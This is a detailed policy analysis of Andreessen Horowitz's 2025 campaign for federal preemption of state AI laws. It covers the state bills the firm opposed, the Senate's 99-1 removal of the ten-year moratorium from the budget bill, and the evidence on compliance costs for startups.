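# Andreessen Horowitz's support for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

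## What Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to do

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a California venture capital firm founded in 2009 by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It raises money from outside investors to buy stakes in young technology companies, many of which now build AI, and earns a return if they grow. In 2025 the firm pressed for federal preemption of state AI laws because it wanted Congress, rather than fifty state legislatures, to decide how companies may build AI models. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a post on the firm's website, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) counted more than 100 AI laws enacted by states in 2024 and none by Congress.

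In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), said that bad government policy was the greatest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the largest technology companies. They were particularly worried about regulatory capture, in which big companies help write rules that only big companies can afford to follow. They promised to support politicians who back Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. Three of their staff do most of the detailed work on AI policy: Collin McCune, who runs government affairs; Matt Perault, the head of AI policy, who was at Facebook from 2011 to 2019 and joined the firm in November 2024; and Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer.

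The firm has a financial stake in these rules, and its staff admit it. On a September 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, McCune conceded that he sounds as if he is "pitching my book" when he tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's. Perault said the funds run for ten years, so the firm would lose money on products that people come to regard as scams. This gives the firm a reason to prevent harms that customers notice and blame on the product, but much less reason to protect a job applicant whom somebody else's software has screened out.

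### Preemption with and without a replacement

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails wherever the two conflict. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel discussion that Perault hosted, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem described its forms. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states from passing certain kinds of law. In conflict preemption, a state law is displaced because a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or because it undermines the federal law's purpose. In field preemption, federal regulation covers a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state law.

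Kedem told Perault that Congress can preempt a state AI law without legislating on the same subject. For example, it would not have to pass its own transparency rule for AI models to override the states' transparency rules. There must still be some federal law for the state law to conflict with. Kedem's example was Section 230, the 1990s statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, which blocked many state tort claims without being a tort law itself.

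Congress can also suspend state law by forbidding states to enforce their AI rules for some years, without writing any of its own. The 2025 moratorium did this. Its text, which appears in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, provided that no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. For a startup, this has much the same effect as replacing state rules with a federal one, since both remove the fifty sets of state rules. But a tenant rejected by an algorithm could invoke the federal AI rule if Congress replaced state law, whereas a suspension would leave the tenant at most whatever general law, such as civil rights law, still applies.

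William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, explained that Congress may block state laws but may not order states to pass laws or enforce federal ones. He also thought a very broad ban could run into legal trouble in areas that states have long governed, such as malpractice standards for doctors who use AI in diagnosis.

### The state laws the firm objected to

Perault and Ramaswamy singled out measures in Colorado, New York and California. All have changed a great deal since.

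Colorado's SB 205, from 2024, was the only one already enacted. It required developers of high-risk AI systems and businesses deploying them to use reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful bias in decisions such as hiring or lending. It also required related assessments and disclosures. Governor Jared Polis signed it, then campaigned to amend it and supported the federal moratorium. The legislature postponed it in 2025, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates its repeal to May 14, 2026. It never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC*. The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, developers will have to tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are and what categories of data were used to train it.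 Deployers will have to notify people in advance, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had kept the January date and offered only a non-binding promise of lenient enforcement.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dealt with catastrophic misuse or failure of the most powerful models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol before deploying a model, describe their testing in detail, and put in safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

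The firm opposed this bill. City & State New York (2025) reported a memo of opposition from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors to which the firm belongs. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, backed by the firm and Y Combinator, another startup investor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act with amendments. She had proposed replacing its text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, according to sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). These reports establish that the firm lobbied, but not that the lobbying caused her to seek the changes.

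The RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must all publish transparency reports and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

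A $500 million threshold did not settle the complaint about startups. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network coalition thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised Little Tech's needs but objected that the act still added to a patchwork of state rules. Perault had said on the September podcast that people often reassure him that a rule will affect only three or five companies. He replies that the firm wants a market with more than five companies at the frontier.

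California's AB 1018 would have regulated automated decisions about apartment leases, school admissions, hiring, firing and promotion, among other things. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the bill, called it similar to the Colorado law. The version the firm criticised in September 2025 would have made developers run "performance evaluations" for disparate impacts (outcomes that fall harder on some groups), undergo outside audits and designate an employee to oversee compliance. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, postponed it for a year that month in the face of more than 70 opponents. It returned in August 2026 without the audits and impact assessments, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), an account from a business group that still opposed it. Developers would mainly have had to give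 deployers instructions and technical information. The Senate did not pass this version before the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead.

None of the 2025 texts, then, is in force, and each state moved in the firm's direction without any act of Congress.

### What the firm proposed instead

Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, made the first proposal on February 4, just after a competitive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington. Under it, Congress would take over all law on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, as well as liability for content and intellectual property, and the Federal Trade Commission would lead enforcement. States would keep enforcing existing law on consumer protection, crime, civil rights and antitrust. They would also keep control of business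 registration and insurance, and could run regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products for a short time under modified rules. Perault did not name any duty that Congress should place on developers.

Near the end, Perault brought up a moratorium on state regulation, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed. States would stop regulating for a fixed period while policymakers gathered evidence. He saw advantages in letting a national approach take hold while the technology was young and having states regulate later, after an "initial learning period". He didn't suggest how long the moratorium should last or ask that federal rules come first. A ten-year version reached Congress that spring.

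In March the firm answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, summarised the submission under three headings: federal leadership over the market for AI models, regulation of harms instead of model development, and public investment in infrastructure and talent. States would police harmful conduct within their borders. To support the second heading, they wrote that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does punish people who use one to hurt somebody. This analogy depends heavily on the choice of product, because federal law dictates a good deal about how to build a car or an aircraft. The submission again contained no new duty for developers. The firm asked the government to confirm that copyright law protects the training of models, and to set up a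 National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers access to computing power, data and evaluation tools.

The nine-pillar plan of December 2025, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, has more law in it. Four pillars concern workers, infrastructure, research and government services. The other five divide up powers and duties:

- **Harmful uses.** Existing criminal, civil rights, consumer and antitrust law would apply to AI. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps and get the money and expertise to bring cases.
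- **Children.** Those under 13 would need parental consent to use AI services. Where a provider knows that a user is 13 to 17, it would have to offer parental controls and disclose that the system is neither human nor a licensed professional. Providers would also need protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- **National security.** A federal technical office could test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or nuclear attacks or the ability to evade human control. The plan doesn't oblige developers to hand over models for testing, or to hold one back after a bad result.
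- **Transparency.** Developers of base models would disclose who built the model; when it came out and what period its training data covers; its intended uses and its types of input and output; the languages it supports; and its terms of service or licence. Less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights.
- **Federal and state roles.** Congress would lead on model development. States would enforce their own criminal and civil laws against harmful uses, in areas including civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and might lead in insurance and education. The statute would confirm their power to regulate AI use and to hear tort claims.

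The states' role had grown since February, when Perault wrote mostly about enforcing existing laws, because the power to regulate use also covers new laws. The "model facts" are limited, and a developer could provide all of them without running a single safety test. New York, by contrast, will require a safety framework from the largest companies and incident reports from every frontier developer.

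### Where use ends and development begins

The central proposal in these documents is that states may punish harmful uses of AI, but only Congress may set rules for how companies build models.

Perault and Ramaswamy mention a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and they put it among the laws that raise no constitutional concern. The deception happens to a person in New York, and the state has always decided who may practise there. This is about as clear as such cases get, although a company would probably comply by changing how its system behaves, perhaps for users everywhere.

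A safety protocol that a developer must have before release, as in the 2025 RAISE Act, falls just as plainly on the other side of the line, because the duty applies before anyone has used the model. On the September podcast, the firm's staff likened such rules to surveillance of people who might one day commit a crime. In a16z's 2026 conversation *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault dismissed impact assessments and audits as "paperwork proposals" with little chance of preventing fraud. He may well be right about fraud, but the RAISE Act is about events that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and prosecution after such an event repairs very little. The firm partly accepts this, since it wants a federal office to test models for the same dangers in advance. The dispute here is over whether the line is in the right place.

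The distinction between regulating AI's use and regulating its development is hard to apply to hiring. The roadmap treats an employer's deployment of a discriminatory tool as harmful use, to which civil rights law should apply. But the employer has usually bought the tool and cannot see how the vendor trained it. SB 205 and AB 1018 therefore put duties on the developer too. The firm counted those duties as regulation of development, although they also aim to keep people in the state from losing jobs because of biased scores. Colorado's new act is harder to classify. In a discrimination suit, 葉 explains, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended and the tool materially influenced the decision. This resembles regulation of use, but a court must examine how the developer built the tool to determine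 its share of the fault.

The firm's wish to leave tort claims with the states also blurs the line between regulating AI development and regulating its use. The roadmap asks judges in negligence cases to consider a defendant's good-faith safeguards, which for a developer are mostly choices about design and testing. A state that can hold developers liable for careless design therefore influences development, though later and through juries. McCune also blurred the line on the September podcast, when he described the federal framework he wanted as covering models "and hopefully how the models can be used".

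### The objection that this means no regulation

Perault estimates that 99.9% of the people he talks to think the firm wants no regulation. He says they hear "do not regulate development" but miss the firm's support for regulating use, which includes state and federal consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law. McCune added that he could not think of any portfolio company for which the firm argues for zero regulation.

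The objection is wrong if taken literally, as the reply shows, but a narrower version of it holds. The firm argues that government should regulate the use of AI instead of its development, and also that regulating development is Congress's job. If it won both arguments, states could not write rules for building models and Congress would write hardly any. That description fits the firm's proposal in February and March 2025, since neither document named a new federal duty for developers, and fraud and discrimination were already illegal. It fits the December roadmap less well, because the roadmap includes protections for minors and a list of disclosures. But the roadmap does not make the limits on states depend on those provisions, and the bill Congress had taken up earlier in the year contained only the limits.

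## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

That bill was the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package of tax, spending and immigration measures at the centre of President Trump's agenda. The moratorium took up about 450 words of it, according to Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. House Republicans placed it in a section about modernising federal computer systems. Sullivan (2025) reports in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved that section on May 14, 2025, and that the whole bill passed the House on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. That margin poorly reflects support for the moratorium, because members were also voting on taxes and border policy.

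### What the House text barred

Section 43201(c) of the original bill, quoted in Hung (2026), barred states and their subdivisions, such as cities and counties, from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". According to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide sympathetic to the measure, an automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influenced or replaced a human decision. A landlord's tenant-screening score could qualify even if it came from a fairly simple statistical formula.

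The moratorium would still have let states enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, or to streamline licensing, permitting and zoning in ways that helped people adopt it. States could also have charged reasonable, cost-based fees if they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The most important exception was for general laws. A state could have imposed requirements on design, performance, data or liability if federal law imposed them too, or if the state applied them equally to non-AI systems doing a comparable job. It could therefore have enforced a ban on discrimination in lending, but not a rule requiring only lenders that use AI to test for bias.

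Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. For example, a state that wants to stop AI-driven discrimination in loans could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the bill barred states from regulating, so a lender could have challenged that law too, and the state would have had to persuade a court that the exception covered it. The bill also did not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer thought courts might resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour, because judges often presume that Congress does not mean to displace traditional state powers. They added that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption.

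The ban would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable in California alone, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen put the national figure at over 200, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

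Republicans were moving the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Every provision in a reconciliation bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which excludes measures that don't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, assesses each provision, and keeping one that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

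The House version clearly risked violating the Byrd rule. The text in the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that its $500 million was for the Commerce Department to buy AI systems and improve its cybersecurity. The ban would have applied to every state regardless of that funding. Supporters replied, according to Frazier and Thierer, that a uniform national market would raise economic growth and therefore tax revenue. The same argument could be made for almost any deregulation, so accepting it would leave the Byrd rule with little effect.

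Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to make the ban a condition of a federal grant. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays states to extend internet access to places that lack it. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, Cruz's version added $500 million to BEAD, and a state that wanted a share would have to observe what the bill now called a "temporary pause" on AI regulation.

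In late June the parliamentarian ruled that this complied with the Byrd rule, to general surprise. Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades who now lobbies for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group opposed to the moratorium, told Obsolete that he had "never seen that before". A few days later the parliamentarian reopened the decision because the wording might have let the Commerce Department withdraw money from the $42.5 billion BEAD already had if states broke the moratorium, even if they had taken none of the new money. Cruz's revised text ruled this out, but a state that accepted any of the new $500 million would still have risked its entire share of the $42.5 billion if it didn't comply.

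An even split among the fifty states would give each $10 million of the new money and $850 million of the old. The real shares vary widely. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that this equalled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. The offer was therefore most tempting to poorer, more rural states, which had passed fewer AI laws. California and New York, whose bills Andreessen Horowitz was fighting, could have kept regulating by turning down a small grant. Getting the parliamentarian's approval had meant losing much of what the firm's side wanted.

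### How the text compared with the firm's request

In its March submission to the White House, the firm asked for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". The moratorium went well beyond development. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* listed new AI laws on hiring, housing and government benefits among those it would cover, and most such laws concern how people use AI systems. The moratorium would probably also have blocked New York's proposal on chatbots posing as professionals, though the firm's own staff saw no constitutional problem with it. General laws against fraud and discrimination would have survived, as the firm wanted, but most new laws aimed at particular uses of AI would not have.

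The text also supplied no federal standard. In this it was closer to the moratorium Perault had discussed favourably in February than to the federal leadership the firm requested in March. Other companies had also asked for more than a ban. According to Obsolete, OpenAI asked in its submission for a voluntary national framework, and Google asked in its own for a unified one focused on national security. The trade group TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium, but only on laws about developing frontier models and only until Congress adopted national standards.

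### What the firm did, and whose idea it was

The firm almost certainly supported the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called it "a top priority" for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, and reported that Marc Andreessen publicly shared posts on X in favour of it on June 25. Those posts came a month after the House vote, so they are evidence that the firm supported the moratorium but not that it wrote it.

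The firm's lobbying disclosures provide limited evidence of its work on the moratorium. It spent $650,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second, when the moratorium was before Congress, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Axios highlighted digital assets and anti-money-laundering proposals from the second-quarter filing. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that spending rose to $1.3 million in the third quarter, on digital assets, AI, tax, financial technology, open-source AI and the annual defence bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium on the first day of that quarter, so nearly all of the money went on later lobbying. *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, a Bloomberg investigation by Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), gives a 2025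 total of $3.53 million, compared with the $1.7 million for 2024 reported in Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

The firm also hired outside lobbyists, including BGR, which registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives (2025) in March to lobby for it on AI and digital assets. The Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a profile by a watchdog critical of the firm, counts $270,000 in payments to BGR through 2025 and larger sums to three other lobbying firms since 2023. These totals cover all lobbying for Andreessen Horowitz, including a great deal on cryptocurrency, so they don't show how much it spent on the moratorium.

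Meta and Anthropic both spent more on lobbying in the second quarter than Andreessen Horowitz did. Meta reported $5.8 million. Anthropic, an AI company that opposed the moratorium, spent $910,000 and listed the budget bill's AI provisions among its lobbying issues. American Edge, a group that Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium. The US Chamber of Commerce and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also publicly backed it.

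The claim that Andreessen Horowitz was the source of the provision comes from a tech lobbyist who spoke to Obsolete anonymously. The lobbyist called the moratorium a "fluke" and said that the largest companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy, while the less experienced venture capitalists asked for exactly what they wanted. This account is plausible and fits the firm's general manner in Washington, but the lobbyist opposed the moratorium and works in an industry where it is convenient to blame an unpopular idea on somebody else. Obsolete's other anonymous source, a consultant to groups fighting the measure, named Meta and Andreessen Horowitz as the most aggressive opponents of state safety laws, but also described the provision as a coordinated effort by tech companies facing bills in several states. Van Beek, who spoke on the record, said only that the firm and other tech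 lobbyists were "certainly pushing" it.

The idea of a moratorium predates the firm's involvement. Obsolete traces it to Adam Thierer, who co-wrote the guide to the House text and had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. A bipartisan House task force on AI discussed preemption that December, and Van Beek recalls that it paired the idea with a strong federal standard. In February the task force's Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, still insisted on that pairing, saying, "We can't preempt something with nothing." By May he was a leading advocate of a provision that would preempt state laws without a federal standard. Perault's February post, with its "initial learning period", borrowed from this discussion.

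So the firm did not invent the moratorium. It may have persuaded House Republicans to drop the federal standard and put what was left into a budget bill, but the only source for that is the anonymous lobbyist. *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, Minkin's analysis for the campaign-finance group Issue One, describes the ban as heavily backed by Big Tech, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a venture capital firm pressed reluctant tech giants into supporting it.

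### How the moratorium failed

Republican opposition mattered most. Democrats were united against the whole tax bill, so its supporters could lose only three Republican senators. An amendment to remove the moratorium needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it.

Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would nullify state laws on AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Seventeen Republican governors objected, Inside Privacy reports, as did legislators from all fifty states. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the governors, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Many of the governors had signed AI laws, and Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican senators worried about both those laws and the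 broadband grants. The funding condition had got the moratorium past the Byrd rule but gave rural-state Republicans a new reason to dislike it.

A second group of conservatives distrusted the technology companies. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most prominent of them in the Senate. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would vote against the entire bill if it came back with the moratorium. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, was among the commentators who accused the administration of indulging tech billionaires, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories*. Birnbaum and Seddiq credit influencers in Trump's movement, Republican governors and child-safety groups with blocking the ban. They do not single out Bannon, and his effect on the vote is uncertain.

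Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay quoted by Obsolete. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that without a plan for federal action, states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. Obernolte had warned about the same gap in February.

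Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to mimic musicians' voices without consent, and the music industry is a major employer in Nashville. She had promised to strip the moratorium from the bill, but shortly before the vote she agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses.

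Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a summary that Obsolete reproduces, the Institute for Law & AI expected much litigation over that phrase. A company sued under the ELVIS Act could have argued that a rule about AI voice cloning burdens AI disproportionately, since the rule is in a sense meant to do that. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers".

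Blackburn abandoned the agreement within a day. In a floor speech quoted in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, she listed federal bills on online privacy and AI replicas that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had passed such laws instead. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", though Trump never endorsed it in public. Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed opponents including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, but he did not mention the Republican governors.

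Early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced his retirement two days earlier, cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 later that day, and Trump signed it on July 4.

The 99 votes exaggerate how many senators opposed a moratorium. Cruz had spent weeks trying to save it but voted to remove it, as Bloomberg reported in Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Before the vote, reporters had found only about half a dozen Republican senators with objections or doubts, and one of them, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, thought only that ten years "might be a little long". Once Blackburn sided with the Democrats, the moratorium was almost certainly lost, and most other Republicans had little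 to gain from defending it on the record. A vote on the five-year compromise a day earlier might have been close. Still, only one senator, who was retiring, was willing to vote publicly to keep the provision.

### The firm's account of the defeat

McCune said on a16z's podcast in September 2025 that people had come to believe the moratorium would prohibit all state law for ten years. He called this a misreading of the text and added that he wasn't sure the firm would fully agree with such a policy anyway. He has a point about general laws, which the text explicitly spared. But the attorneys general were mostly objecting to the moratorium's effect on laws written specifically for AI, and they were largely right about those.

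McCune also blamed what he called the "doomer crowd or the safety crowd", which he said had spent a decade building influence and had recruited other industries to help. Such groups did lobby hard, but their lobbying can hardly explain the opposition of seventeen Republican governors, which McCune did not mention.

His point about procedure is better. The moratorium was in a reconciliation bill, which could not be filibustered. But reconciliation also made the vote party-line, he said, so no AI provision could attract Democratic votes and one or two Republican senators were enough to defeat it. The anonymous consultant on the opposing side had told Obsolete much the same in June, saying that by attaching the moratorium to Trump's main bill, the companies had made it harder for potential Democratic allies to oppose any AI regulation.

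Above all, McCune thought that the supporters of preemption, inside and outside the industry, were "just not organized". The campaign had the backing of Meta, the Chamber of Commerce and White House advisers, but his description fits a *Politico* report from May, cited by Obsolete, that companies disagreed about how strong federal rules should be and that "nobody quite knows what to ask for". McCune said that the firm had since worked to align large, medium and small companies, explain its proposals better and build up its political operation, to be in a better position next time.

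Asked what Congress and the states should each do, Perault repeated the firm's distinction between development and harmful use, though he granted that state legislators had some reason to say they must act because Congress had not. McCune then said that the firm was "not talking about preempting all state law" and put a federal framework, which the moratorium had lacked, first among its aims. In July, Brad Carson, who leads the opposing group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had concluded from the vote that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter".

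## Do state AI laws hurt startups and help China?

Andreessen Horowitz claims that differing state AI laws cost startups more than they cost large companies, and that whatever slows American developers helps Chinese ones. The evidence for the first claim is better, although nobody has properly measured the costs for AI.

### The startup argument

Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A company has to read the law, work out whether it applies, write the documents and perhaps pay an auditor, which takes similar effort whether the product has a thousand users or a hundred million. Perault wrote in February 2025 that large platforms may have thousands of lawyers, and enough engineers to handle state requirements without disturbing their main products. Some startups don't have one full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off the product they are trying to sell. If another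 state passes a different law, they must repeat some of this work. Large rivals hardly notice these costs, so the laws strengthen their position.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to examine. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs any company $200,000 a year.

| Invented case | Yearly cost | Share of a $2 million budget | Share of a $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | $200,000 | 10% | 0.002% |
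| Five states whose laws share nothing | $1 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| Five states, where each further law adds a fifth of the first cost | $360,000 | 18% | 0.0036% |
| Five states whose laws all exempt small firms | $0 for the startup | 0% | as above |

The firm is right that a fixed cost favours larger companies. But how much this startup loses, from nothing to half its budget, depends on how many laws apply to it, how much they overlap and whom they exempt. This startup, for example, is far too small to reach the computing threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

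Working out whether an exemption applies can also cost money. On a16z's September podcast, Perault gave the example of Colorado's original act, under which a startup with no general counsel had to decide whether its product was a high-risk use of AI. A computing threshold is much easier to check.

### How many laws apply

The firm and its allies often cite the number of bills. Perault and Ramaswamy counted more than 1,000 state AI proposals in 2025. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) puts the 2026 figure at over 1,500 by March.

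Most state bills fail, and many that mention AI don't regulate it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that roughly 40 percent of the 2025 bills were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. Roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. If bills on developers pass as often as others, 1,000 bills would yield about a dozen laws that bind developers. Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

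Counts of enacted laws support the same conclusion. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* lists 136, of which 26 put specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Another 19 regulate only the government's own use of AI, and 26 contain no mandates at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI, of which about 20 passed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* reaches a higher count of 276 enacted bills by including, among other things, state budgets with money for AI research.

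Laws that bind model developers are rarer still. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, examined the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 and found only one, Colorado's, with significant requirements for AI development. By contrast, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or non-consenting adults, and 17 passed rules on AI in political advertising. A startup that sells hiring software in many states has more to worry about than one that makes accounting software, which can ignore nearly all of these laws. The hiring startup's burden would grow quickly if states added 26 new mandates a year.

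### What Europe's privacy law cost

The best evidence that compliance costs fall harder on small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that profits then fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

Their source is the working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). In it, Chen, Frey and Presidente studied about 698,000 companies with patents in 61 countries between 2011 and 2020. They calculated the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU, then tested whether firms in industries with higher shares did worse after 2018 than firms in industries with lower shares. On average, profits fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent.

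The figures of 12 percent and just under 5 percent apply only to information technology firms, as Tech Monitor reported. The fall in profits for large IT firms was not statistically significant. Across all industries, small firms' profits fell only about one percentage point more than large firms'. "Small" meant fewer than 500 employees, which includes companies many times the size of a startup with no lawyer. The database also overrepresents large, old and productive firms, so it is a poor guide to the effects on a five-person startup.

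The published version of the study reports much smaller effects. Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* appeared in March 2024, eighteen months before the firm's post. It removed European firms from the main sample and measured exposure only by sales to consumers. It found no significant average effect across all industries. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent, and the effect faded about a year after enforcement began.

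When the paper measured firm size by employment, small firms' profits fell by about two percentage points more than large firms' did, but the difference disappeared when it measured size by sales. The paper still concluded that smaller companies had borne the main burden, but warned that its data were not well suited to the question and that the results were not necessarily causal. Andreessen Horowitz would have done better to cite this version, which supports its general point but not the 12 percent figure.

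Other research also gives the firm some support. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that the literature mostly, though not always, reports harm to firms. He also noted that it is hard to find companies unaffected by the GDPR to use as a comparison. Frey and Presidente cite a 2020 study by Bessen and colleagues of mostly American AI startups. Those with European customers were more likely to have created a new position or moved resources to deal with the GDPR, which is very close to what Perault describes.

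However, these studies show the effects of demanding rules rather than of a patchwork, because the GDPR is a single law for the whole EU. A federal AI law with equally demanding rules could burden startups in the same way. The studies are therefore better evidence for lighter rules or exemptions for small firms than for federal preemption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the same studies that uniform duties burden small firms most, and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold.

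### Laws that conflict and laws that differ

Supporters of preemption often call state AI laws "conflicting". Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, argued in June 2025 that the laws vary in definitions, scope and enforcement but rarely conflict in the strict sense of one state requiring what another forbids. On Twitter, he asked the moratorium's supporters for a counterexample. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of contradictory requirements.

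Lovely discussed one apparent conflict between state laws. Colorado's original act would have made companies keep hiring data to prove that they had not discriminated, while California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted. But California's law allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise found in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting laws had not occurred.

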